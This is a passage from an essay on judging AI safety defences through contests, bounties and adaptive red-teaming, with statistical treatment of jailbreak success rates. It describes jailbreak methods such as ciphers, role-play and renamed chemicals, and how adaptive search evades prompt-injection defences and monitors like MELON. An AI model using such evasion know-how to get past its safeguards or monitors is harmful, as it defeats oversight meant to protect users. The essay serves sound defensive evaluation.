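A harmful response that is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version as from the original model therefore counts as one thousandth of a success. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, so Anthropic could use it on Claude but Irarrázaval couldn't.

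Very large samples also make the judge's mistakes more serious. Suppose the program that checks responses wrongly flags one safe response in 10,000. With 10,000 responses per request, it would flag at least one response for 63% of requests, even if the model never did anything harmful. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives an example in which repeating unchanged requests seemed to succeed 100% of the time when the check only looked for phrases of refusal. The success rate was 50% when a language model judged the content, and 42% in an informal manual review. Some of the extra successes that come with more sampling may be incoherent text that the judge wrongly counts as harmful. Checking whether Fiu leaked a known secret would be easier, although an email could reveal it in an encoded form.

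Angell and colleagues also had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ordinary ways each, without designing the rewordings as attacks. These often changed the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. For example, Phi-4 responded harmfully to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes about once in a million tries, but one rewording raised this to 19%. For Fiu, this suggests that a failed email is weak evidence that a close variant would also fail, even when we would classify both as the same idea.

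They then tried to predict the worst case among requests outside the sample. If *F*(*τ*) is the share of inputs with an elicitation probability of at most *τ*, the chance that at least one of *n* new inputs exceeds *τ* is

1 − *F*(*τ*)^*n*

They estimated *F* directly from 30% of the rewordings and predicted the other 70% well. This avoids assuming a type of tail, but it can't extrapolate beyond the sample. If no input in the sample exceeds *τ*, then *F*(*τ*) is 1 and the predicted risk is zero for any *n*. The test was also fairly easy because the predicted set was only about 2.3 times as large as the sample. If they split the rewordings at random one by one, nearly every new input was also closely related to one in the sample.

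### Power laws in repeated sampling

Best-of-N jailbreaking, which Hughes and colleagues introduced in 2024, tries *N* variants of a harmful request and keeps the first that works. It needs no access to the model's internals. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) recounts that Hughes and colleagues found that −ln of the average success rate seemed to follow a power law in *N*, falling by the same factor each time *N* increases tenfold.

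Suppose 10% of harmful requests succeed within 10 tries and 30% within 100. The power law then predicts 53% within 1,000 and 72% within 10,000. The calculation is the same as the one for elicitation probabilities, but it forecasts the share of requests that succeed within *N* tries, whereas Jones and colleagues forecast how good the best input is.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the power law comes from averaging over requests. If each attempt at a single request succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of failing *N* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which falls exponentially. Easy requests succeed early, so the remaining failures increasingly come from requests with a tiny *p*. If there are enough of those, the average failure rate falls much more slowly than the rate for any single request. Llama 3 8B had too few such requests, and its average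 success rate didn't follow a power law.

In the beta-binomial model, the chance that all *N* tries fail becomes proportional to *N*^(−*α*) as *N* grows. If *α* is 0.01, as in the crowd with large differences in skill, making ten times as many tries reduces that chance by only about 2%, so an attacker does better by moving to another request.

Feng and colleagues extend the model to a stream of messages in which only some are attacks, like Fiu's inbox, which also received friendly greetings. If a share *h* of the messages are attacks on randomly chosen requests, and the average attack succeeds with probability *q*, the chance of at least one success in *N* messages is 1 − (1 − *hq*)^*N*. With a *q* of 0.1%, the chance for 1,000 messages falls from 63% if all of them are attacks to about 10% if a tenth are.

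Later work has questioned the power law. Some researchers reported that at very large *N* the success rate begins to improve exponentially. *Escaping Alignment* attributes this to the limited size of the test sets. In a set of a few hundred requests, once *N* is large enough, the average depends mostly on the hardest request and so behaves like a single request. The paper also argues that the power law was never exact, and proposes a distribution in which requests with a tiny *p* become rare faster than a power law allows, so the exponent changes with *N*. This may hardly affect a power-law forecast from 100 tries to 1,000, but a forecast to a million could be badly wrong.

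There is a more basic problem if the *N* tries aren't really different. When *k* of *M* stored tries succeeded, the chance that a random *N* of them include at least one success is

1 − C(*M* − *k*, *N*) / C(*M*, *N*)

If five of 1,000 stored tries succeeded, a random 100 of them would include at least one success about 41% of the time. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that this calculation is correct for the stored tries however they were produced, but describes an attacker only if each try is a new one. In one of the paper's experiments, the stored responses were all genuine but amounted to one attempt repeated many times. Getting new tries requires random variation in either how the attacker writes the request or how the target responds.

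### A score that sampling could not protect

Earlier work in AI security tested extreme value theory on image classifiers. A small change to an image, often invisible to people, can make a classifier mistake one object for another. Researchers usually measured robustness by running known attacks and recording the smallest change that worked, but a better attack might need an even smaller one. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed a score called CLEVER that doesn't depend on any particular attack.

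The method depends on how fast the classifier's output can change. Suppose the correct label leads another label by a margin *g*, and within some distance *R* of the image this margin never changes faster than *L* per unit of distance. An attacker then has to move the image by at least *g*/*L* to close the gap. If *g* is 6 and *L* is 3, no change smaller than 2 can close it, provided *R* is at least 2.

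*L*, the steepest slope anywhere near the image, is hard to find. Weng and colleagues sampled 500 batches of 1,024 random points around each image and recorded the steepest slope in each batch. They fitted a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima and used its upper limit as *L*. The score is the smaller of *g*/*L* and *R*.

A standard statistical test failed to reject the reverse Weibull distribution for nearly all images. The score is meant to be a lower bound on the change an attack needs. For two of three large networks, it was below the smallest change found by attacks for at least 96% of images. For the third, Inception-v3, attacks succeeded with changes smaller than the score for up to 25% of images in one comparison, although the difference was usually small.

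Goodfellow (2018) showed in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* how the score could fail completely. If a vulnerable classifier is given a first step that rounds each pixel to one of 255 levels, the image hardly changes, so the classifier remains about as vulnerable as before. But its output is now flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps. Random points land on the flat parts, where the slope is zero, so the classifier scores as extremely robust. This is an example of gradient masking, in which a defence hides the slopes that attackers and testers rely on without removing the weakness.

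A true staircase breaks the theory's assumptions because its slope has no finite maximum. Goodfellow therefore replaced the jumps with steep ramps, which satisfy the assumptions. The narrower the ramps, the less likely a random point is to land on one. If the input is a single number and the ramps cover one ten-millionth of its range, 512,000 random points will miss them all about 95% of the time. No curve fitted to such a sample can recover the steepest slope, so the result is, as Goodfellow noted, only an estimate of a bound and not a bound.

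In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied that they had designed the score for people who can see inside the network. Such a person can keep the rounding when running the classifier but ignore it when calculating slopes, since a rounded image is nearly the same as the original. Weng and colleagues tested this on 100 images with a large network. For a randomly chosen wrong label, the average score was 0.36 without a defence, 0.26 with coarser colours and 0.28 with JPEG compression. The defences no longer made the network look safer, and Weng and colleagues concluded that they had resolved the concern.

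The reply works for masks that the tester knows about. But Goodfellow had already accepted that such a tester might work around the problem, and was more worried about failures that give no warning. For example, rounding errors can unintentionally flatten a slope. Weng and colleagues handle some of these cases by reading the network's output before the step where such flattening often happens, but they don't offer a general way to tell a robust network from a masked one.

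*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) compared these estimates with the true maximum slope, which it calculated for small networks. On networks that distinguish handwritten ones from sevens, CLEVER's estimate was 37% too low on average, and the steepest slope among random points was 42% too low. A slope that is 37% too low makes the safe distance look about 59% larger than it is. On networks trained on artificial data, CLEVER's estimate was 28% too high and the random-point estimate was 33% too low. Extreme value theory therefore improved the estimate only slightly on the digit networks and overcorrected on the others.

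*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) found much smaller errors, averaging about 1%, but with rare large ones. At one point in a network's training, CLEVER put the maximum slope at about 127, although it was below 4 at every other point. Only a method with guaranteed bounds could show that the 127 was wrong. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still presents CLEVER as the way to apply extreme value theory to this problem. It may be useful for roughly comparing networks, but relying on it as a guarantee would be unwise.

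### Sampled and optimized maxima

CLEVER and the forecasts by Jones and colleagues both start from random samples, so they are best at predicting what a larger random sample would contain. Such predictions are useful to an owner who worries that one of a billion ordinary users may stumble on a harmful response. But an attacker who searches deliberately can find inputs that even an enormous random sample would miss.

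Jones and colleagues note two errors that deliberate searching can introduce during a test. An optimizer can find inputs too rare to come up in ordinary use, and it can miss others because it searches in the wrong place or gets stuck. The first error matters little to an owner facing determined attackers, who may well run the same search.

The gap can be large, as with a combination lock that has 20 dials of ten digits each. If 2,000 people each try a random combination, the best will typically get about 8 dials right. With 2,000,000 people, the best will get about 11. Someone who knew how many dials each of the 2,000 people got right could forecast the larger group's best result fairly well, and might conclude that the lock would be safe even if everyone on Earth tried it. But if the lock displays how many dials are right after each try, one person can change a single dial at a time and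 open it in fewer than 200 tries. Fiu's contestants had no such feedback, but an attacker with a private copy of the assistant could build a tool to provide it.

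## Allow for the attackers who did not take part

An attacker who has built such a tool may see no reason to enter a public contest. A contest pays a fixed prize once, and the organiser will want to see the winning method and fix the vulnerability. The failures we count come from people who chose to enter, and the most capable attackers probably have the strongest reasons to stay away.

### Who enters a public challenge

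Someone with a working attack can compare the prize with what the attack would earn elsewhere. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a Russian-speaking hacker called Trim built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. Such a tool can bring in money for as long as the jailbreaks work, whereas reporting a jailbreak to Anthropic earns one bounty and probably leads the company to fix the jailbreak.

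Contests also give legal permission only to people who follow the rules and identify themselves to collect the money. Those terms suit a student or a security consultant but not a criminal, and a government hacker's employer would be unlikely to allow it. Publicity similarly attracts people who want recognition and deters those who need to stay anonymous.

Some organisers also turn people away. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants to the first bounty on these filters, based on their available time, experience and ethical judgment (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). Such screening is sensible when participants will try to extract dangerous chemistry, but it excludes the attackers the filters are meant to stop.

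Time limits exclude people less visibly. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods for red-teaming, which means attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. If an expert's method takes a week, a thirty-minute session won't reveal it even when the expert takes part.

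The organiser's instructions affect what people try. Feffer and colleagues gave an AI attacker 45 versions of the instructions, had it write 100 attacks for each, and ran them all against five models. Success rates were higher when the instructions gave examples of harm and lower when they explicitly defined it. All 45 versions came from five templates, so the effects of individual features are hard to separate. But the attacker was the same throughout, which suggests that a contest can miss kinds of attack even when the right people enter.

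### Schneier's argument and a reply

Cryptographer Bruce Schneier's *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998) is the classic case against using contests to demonstrate security. He complains that the rules are usually unfair. Cryptographers normally assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except the secret key, and they count partial breaks as results, but many contests hid the algorithm and accepted only one kind of success. Several widely used secret algorithms were broken within months of becoming public, because few academic analysts had bothered to reconstruct them while they were secret.

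Schneier also objects that nobody controls the analysis. If ten people each spend 100 hours on a contest, they may have done 1,000 hours of useful work, or they may all have tried the same things.

The pay is poor too. At $125 an hour, which Schneier considered a conservative rate for a competent analyst in 1998, a $10,000 prize covers two weeks of work. The analyst may find nothing, lose to someone faster, or win and find that the sponsor refuses to pay. Most good analysts would do better to take a consulting job or study a system that interests them and publish the results.

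Schneier imagines offering $10,000 to the first person who breaks into his house and steals a book. If nobody does, perhaps no burglar heard about the offer, or perhaps one got in, looked around, and decided to come back when there was something more valuable to take. *Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), a reply on the Cypherpunks mailing list, similarly argues that some people able to win a product's cracking contest will keep quiet, wait until the product ships, and use the flaw then.

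Schneier concludes that the burglary contest "proved nothing". This is slightly too strong. Suppose we start with an even chance that somebody capable of the break exists. Let *r* be the chance that this person would have heard of the contest, entered it, succeeded in time and reported the result. If the prize goes unclaimed, the chance that such a person exists falls to

(1 − *r*) / (2 − *r*)

Suppose the person has a 50% chance of hearing about the contest, then a 20% chance of entering, a 50% chance of finishing in time and an 80% chance of reporting the break. Multiplying these gives an *r* of 4%, and the unclaimed prize lowers our estimate only from 50% to 49%. With an *r* of 50%, the estimate would fall to 33%, and with an *r* of 90%, to 9%.

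A contest can raise *r* by offering a larger prize, allowing more time, publishing the design and appointing trusted judges. Schneier accepts that some contests are good, and he praises RSA's challenges to factor large numbers because the researchers who took part were interested in factoring anyway. His own company published its cipher Twofish and offered $10,000 for the best criticism of it, with no fixed definition of success. But he denies that contests are a useful measure of security.

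For most contests Schneier is probably right, because *r* is small or unknown. When it is unknown, an organiser can estimate it by listing the twenty people most likely to succeed and asking each of them afterwards whether they tried, and for how long. The unclaimed prize is good evidence if fifteen of them spent a month on the contest, and weak evidence if none had heard of it.

### Separate limits for hobbyists, professionals and specialists

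Suppose 1,900 hobbyists, 99 professionals and one specialist enter a contest, and all of them fail. If we count each person's whole campaign as one trial, we can calculate an upper limit on the chance of success, *p*, for each group. The rule of three is too rough for a single trial, so for the specialist we use the exact formula, (1 − *p*)^1 = 0.05.

| Kind of attacker | Failures | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
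|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 1,900 | 0.16% |
| Professional | 99 | 3% |
| Specialist | 1 | 95% |
| All together | 2,000 | 0.15% |

The pooled limit of 0.15% is participation-weighted evidence, in which each kind of attacker counts in proportion to how much it took part. The limit applies to the next person from the same crowd, who has a 95% chance of being a hobbyist. If specialists succeeded in half of their campaigns and everyone else always failed, the crowd's overall success rate would be 0.025%, which is still below the limit.

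An owner who expects an attack from a specialist should therefore use the 95% limit, which rules out almost nothing. Lowering it to 3% would require failures by about 100 specialists, and there may not be that many in the world. A well-recorded failure by one specialist can still be useful because it may show how far the attack got, but the success count alone can't support a stronger conclusion.

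This calculation also requires knowing who took part. Irarrázaval couldn't produce such a table for Fiu, because a hobbyist's email looks much like a lazy one from a specialist. Asking entrants about their experience would have helped, although some would have lied.

### When a kind of attacker is missing

Pollsters who interview too few young people give each young respondent extra weight, and we could try the same with attackers. Suppose the real threat consists of 50% hobbyists, 40% professionals and 10% specialists. We would weight each contestant by their group's share of the real threat divided by its share of the contest, or about 0.5 for a hobbyist, 8 for a professional and 200 for the specialist.

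With these shares, the overall success rate could be as high as 9.5% and there would still be a 5% chance of seeing all 2,000 failures. This limit is more than 60 times the pooled limit, and it depends entirely on one person's failure.

If the specialist had not taken part, specialists' share of the contest would be zero, and calculating their weight would require dividing by zero. The exact formula would not rule out any success rate either, because (1 − *p*)^0 equals 1 for every *p* below 100%.

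Reweighting can fail even when every group is present, because it works only if the professionals who entered are like those who didn't. If those with the best unpublished attacks stayed away to keep them secret, giving more weight to the professionals who entered would still underestimate the strongest attackers, and the estimate would seem more reliable than it is.

A worst-case bound avoids guessing by allowing the missing group any success rate from 0% to 100%. If a share *a* of future attackers belongs to that group, and the others succeed at a rate of at most *u*, the overall success rate is at most

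(1 − *a*) × *u* + *a*

With a *u* of 0.15%, the bound is 1.15% if one attacker in 100 is a specialist and about 10% if one in ten is. Recruiting more hobbyists reduces *u* but does not change *a*, so it cannot bring the bound below 1% in the first case.

Worst-case bounds are often too loose to base a decision on. Sensitivity analysis instead shows how the answer changes as we vary the number we don't know. Suppose an owner expects ten specialists to attack, each with an independent chance of success.

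| Assumed success rate of a specialist | Chance that at least one of ten succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0.15%, the pooled limit | 1.5% |
| 3%, the professionals' limit | 26% |
| 30% | 97% |

An owner who will accept at most a 10% chance of a break has to assume that each specialist succeeds no more than about 1% of the time. A contest without specialists gives no direct evidence for that assumption. The owner could look for evidence elsewhere, perhaps by paying some specialists to attack, or could limit the damage from a successful attack so that the assumption matters less.

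### The Bramah lock

Joseph Bramah patented a new kind of lock in 1784. By the usual account, his shop in Piccadilly began displaying a padlock in 1790, with an offer of 200 guineas (£210) to anyone who could make a tool that opened it. Nobody collected the money until the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs did so in 1851. Bramah's firm later said the lock Hobbs opened was nearly forty years old, so it was younger than the challenge.

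There seems to be no record of who tried before him, so we don't know how many people failed in the decades the prize went unclaimed. At least one other person had the right skill. Before the firm improved its design, somebody advertised in the newspapers to open Bramah locks for people who had lost their keys, and reportedly succeeded almost every time. We don't know whether this person ever tried the lock in the window, but steady work opening customers' locks may have paid more than the prize.

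Hobbs had an unusually good reason to try. He was in London for the Great Exhibition, representing Day & Newell, a New York firm that sold a rival lock. In July he had opened a lock by Chubb, another famous English maker, in 25 minutes in front of witnesses. The publicity from beating Bramah was probably worth far more to his employer than the £210 prize.

Hobbs also got good working conditions. Bramah's firm let him take wax impressions of the keyhole and agreed to give him thirty days with the lock, undisturbed and unobserved. Boards enclosed the lock so that he could reach only the keyhole, and three arbitrators supervised the arrangements. He opened the lock after 51 hours of work over 16 days.

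The lock had 18 sliders, and the key had to push each to its own depth. Trying every combination would have taken many lifetimes, but Hobbs could work on each slider separately. He kept a turning pressure on the barrel, felt which sliders resisted, and moved them one at a time with a needle until their notches lined up. He recorded the depths on a strip of brass so that he could continue the next day. False notches in the sliders slowed him down, but the method still worked.

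A published article had explained the principle about twenty years earlier. Hobbs's advantages were experience, purpose-made tools, weeks of access and an employer who stood to gain. Quite possibly, no earlier challenger had all of these.

Bramah's firm paid under protest. It objected that nobody had watched the lockpicker work and that he had screwed equipment to the boards, which a burglar could hardly do unnoticed. After taking the lock apart, it added that the sliders were iron instead of steel and that the keyhole was three times too large. Some of this is fair, since few burglars get 51 hours alone with a lock. But if the lock had these defects, it had them throughout the decades when the firm advertised with it, and offering a prize had not revealed them.

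A few weeks later, Garbutt, a locksmith who had once worked for Bramah, accepted a similar challenge against Day & Newell's own lock. He saw the lock taken apart, received a smaller one to study, and had thirty days to win £200, but he returned the lock unopened. This was a fairer test than most, but with only one contestant, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate of such attackers is still 95%.

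### The Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues' bounty was much better documented. Participants knew how the system worked and had two months to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The top reward was $15,000. About 183 of the 405 people invited counted as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. Together they spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

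The 183 active participants submitted 113 reports, none of which contained a universal jailbreak, even though an answer counted if it had half the detail of one from an unguarded model. By the rule of three, 183 failures put the upper limit on an active participant's chance of success at about 1.6%. Anthropic paid $95,000, mostly for partial successes. This came to about $20 per hour of work, so anyone who could charge Schneier's $125 an hour needed some other reason to take part.

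Willison was disappointed that only a universal jailbreak counted as a full success, and argued that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Nine reports contained acceptable answers to more than six of the ten questions. Sharma and colleagues required a universal jailbreak because a non-expert who wants to make a weapon needs reliable help with nearly every step. That definition of success is reasonable for a non-expert, but a trained chemist stuck on one step might need only one answer.

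One report seemed to show a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens (pieces of text) after the filter had flagged an answer, and they didn't count it as a failure of the filter. Leaving it out makes sense in a study of filters, but a real attacker would have taken the answers anyway.

The filters in this bounty were also too strict for normal use, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a more practical version to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants passed all eight in the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline universal jailbreak.

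Anthropic counted 339 participants, who together spent about 3,700 hours. The participant count seems to include only people who passed the first level, so many more may have tried. Anthropic offered no prize for the first two days. It then offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak, and it paid $55,000 in total for the four winning entries.

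The winners had help that the bounty participants lacked. An automatic grader quickly showed them whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas most bounty participants could submit a report and retry once after feedback. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although it says in normal use it could watch for repeated attacks and fix weaknesses. The winning methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words.

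The system, the questions, the feedback and the crowd all changed between the bounty and the public demonstration, so we can't tell whether better attackers explain the different results. The difference may even be due to chance. If each of the 183 active bounty participants had had a 1 in 339 chance of finding a universal jailbreak, there would have been a 58% chance that they all failed. The demonstration's result also fits within the bounty's upper limit of 1.6%, so it should not have been very surprising.

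### Later versions of the filters

Anthropic continued with larger rewards, offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated system (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*) and later up to $35,000. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of the system. It counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the attack gets answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. A universal jailbreak has to get answers to all eight.

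| Version | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks from the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap filter, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Participants estimated that the four universal jailbreaks of the oldest version took an average of 27 hours to find. The one in the second row took 100 hours. Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the final version, which Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes as having the lowest rate of successful attacks of any approach the company had tested.

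That is true of the observed rates, but the counts are small. If queries are independent and the final version is only as good as the one before it, we would expect 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and we would see one or none almost half the time. Even if universal jailbreaks were as easy to find as in the oldest version, a test of this length would find none about a third of the time. The final version may well be the best of the four, but this bounty is weak evidence for that.

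The bounty on the version with two successive filters is the clearest example of attackers who did not take part. It produced no universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries, but Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks of the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools. An owner who had seen only the bounty results could not have learned this from them, however the owner weighted them.

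They don't identify these experts. They do thank the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking various versions, without saying which. Xander Davies, who works at UK AISI, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) a 100% success rate across the systems tested, although the time needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Recording the time is useful because it can show which defence is stronger even when a group always succeeds. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks of the best-defended systems.

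Specialists may also arrive with methods they developed elsewhere. In June 2026 a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, but Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to the security company 0DIN worked on the model on its first day, down from 91 for Opus 4.8. This is 0DIN's own count, and its definition of a jailbreak may be looser than Anthropic's. Still, if a contest had begun that day, some people would already have had those 11 methods, and they might not have entered.

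### A contest that nobody won

In the mid-1980s, the designers of an encryption algorithm called FEAL published an encrypted file and offered a prize to the first person to recover the original text. Schneier reports that nobody won, although cryptographers later broke the algorithm repeatedly and everyone agreed it was badly flawed. Schneier doesn't mention how many people tried or how much they could have won.

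The rules may explain much of the failure. The methods that broke FEAL typically rely on the attacker having both the original and the encrypted text of some messages, and sometimes on choosing the originals. The contest supplied only an encrypted file. So an expert could have known how to break the algorithm in normal use and still been unable to claim the prize.

People remember FEAL's contest because the algorithm turned out to be weak, and they still tell the story of Hobbs. They have little reason to write about a contest that ends without a winner and has no sequel. We therefore can't use these cases to estimate how often challenges that survive at first are later broken. If one challenge in ten is eventually broken, and people are ten times as likely to retell those that are, broken challenges will make up about 53% of the ones we hear about.

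## Test the defence with attackers who adapt to it

FEAL's designers would have learned more by asking a few good cryptographers, with the access a real attacker would have, to break that one algorithm. The owner of an AI system can run the same kind of test with an adaptive attacker, who designs the attack for that defence and revises it after each failure. Compared with the typical person who wrote to Fiu, such an attacker knows more about the defence, gets feedback from it, and spends far more effort on it.

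### What knowledge, feedback and effort add

An experiment on a defence called MELON shows that attackers benefit from knowing how a defence works. MELON protects an AI agent from prompt injection by running it twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless instruction to summarise whatever the agent's tools returned. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, text in the tool results, rather than the user's request, probably caused the action, so MELON raises an alarm.

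Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked MELON with an automated search that succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any information about the defence. When they gave the search a full description of MELON, it quickly found injections that took effect during the user's real task but not during MELON's second run. This raised the success rate to 95%, eliminating about four fifths of the failures.

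Feedback matters because first attempts are often poor. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li let an AI attacker read a defender's replies and change its approach from round to round. In their 21 scenarios, the success rate was at most 1% when they counted only the attacker's first turn, before it had learned anything. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker against another defence, Data Sentinel. Its early attempts all scored badly, but midway through training it found a few that partly worked and rapidly refined them into a reliable attack.

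More attempts also help, but with diminishing returns. *AttriGuard* (2026) used an adapted version of the same search and raised the limit from 200 attempts per case to 500. The success rate rose from 82% to 90% against MELON, and from 52% to 57% against a filter called PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues allowed 800 attempts, but their search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200.

### Propose, score, select, update

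Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks as a loop with four steps. The attacker proposes some candidate inputs, scores how well each one did, selects the most promising, and updates the method for proposing the next ones. They used four versions of this loop:

- In a search, one language model writes new candidates after reading earlier ones and their results. Theirs wrote eight per round and kept a varied collection of the best, so that it wouldn't get stuck on one idea.
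- In reinforcement learning, the attacking model's own weights change, making inputs like the successful ones more likely. Theirs ran 32 sessions of five tries for each case.
- Gradient methods calculate which change to the input would help most. They need access to the target's internals and are still unreliable for text, because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount.
- People do all four steps themselves.

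Whether the attack loop can improve depends largely on how it scores each attempt. If the score records only success or failure, the attacker has nothing to improve on until the first success, and the search is close to random guessing. Nasr and colleagues therefore had another model read the target's output and rate each failed attempt from 1 to 10. The rating shows the attacker which failures came closer, like the lock that displays how many dials are right.

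Suppose an attacker starts with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt and makes eight attempts in each of seven rounds. If the attacker learns nothing between rounds, the chance of at least one success in the 56 attempts is about 5%. If the attacker learns enough to double the chance per attempt after every round, the overall chance is about 65%. The first two rounds look almost the same in both cases, so we can't tell from a log of early failures which attacker we face.

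### The image classifiers

Researchers first learned to insist on adaptive attacks while studying image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference. The developers of all nine had claimed, without a mathematical proof, that their defence was robust against an attacker who could see inside the network.

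Seven of the nine defences relied on hiding or scrambling the slopes that attackers follow, the weakness behind the CLEVER dispute. Athalye and colleagues broke six completely and one partially. When a defence changed the image at random, for example, they averaged the slope over many random changes. The other two trained the classifier on attack images, and the stronger one still classified 47% of attacked images correctly. The results of Athalye and colleagues' attacks on it were consistent with its developers' claims.

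The obvious remedy was for developers to run adaptive attacks on their own defences, and by 2020 nearly all did, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 recent defences and broke all of them, although the developers had already run adaptive attacks on almost all of them.

Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so the sample wasn't random. But they reported every one, whatever the result. The developers of 12 defences agreed that the attacks worked, and the developers of the other didn't reply.

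The successful attacks used known techniques and were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. Many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had set the attack to maximise a quantity that didn't correspond to success, so it could have failed even if it had found the maximum.

Adaptive attacks now look easier to automate than Tramèr and colleagues concluded. They thought nobody could automate them, because each defence needed its own attack. But Nasr and colleagues used one search program against eight language-model defences, though people still decided which method to use on each defence and how to score the results.

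### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attack success rates previously reported for most of them were near zero, but those rates typically came from tests that used a fixed list of old attacks or a generic automated attack with a small budget.

The defences work in four ways. Three change the prompt: Spotlighting marks which text to trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds wording optimized to discourage harmful answers. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate filters that look for attacks. Data Sentinel and MELON run a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

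Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, and 98% of the time against RPO. Against Data Sentinel, they made the model do the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that attackers succeeded 2% of the time, but the search succeeded 96% of the time.

The table shows results for the other seven defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for AI agents. Nasr and colleagues used 80 scenarios and counted a scenario as broken if any of up to 800 attempts worked. The fixed attack is a standard text that comes with AgentDojo.

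| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% |

The gap between the fixed attack and the search is far too large to be due to chance, although with 80 scenarios, differences of a few percentage points may be. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked, even without a defence. A developer who tested a new defence on that model with that attack would have seen a perfect result whatever the defence did.

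PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without it. RIMR raised the same concern about Fiu, that an agent can become hard to attack by becoming useless. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would stay as robust if their owners tuned them to raise an acceptable number of false alarms.

GPT-5 Mini was clearly harder to attack than Gemini. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would also produce a high success rate on it. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

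### A contest in which every defence fell

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. It had 40 challenges based on AgentDojo, covering five of the defences and ten models. Contestants wrote text for the agent to read during a task, then watched its reasoning and actions. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence, but between them they beat all 40 challenges.

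Most attempts still failed. Nasr and colleagues give success rates for 30 combinations of model and defence, and in 18 of them fewer than 5% of submissions worked. With the MELON defence on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate was 0.4%, or one in 250. If attempts are independent, someone who makes 250 of them at that rate has a 63% chance of at least one success, and someone who makes 1,000 has a 98% chance.

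A few of the published rates are 0.0%, which may be due to rounding, because one success in 3,000 submissions would appear as 0.0%. The contest counted an attack only if the agent also finished the user's task, a stricter rule than the one for the automated search.

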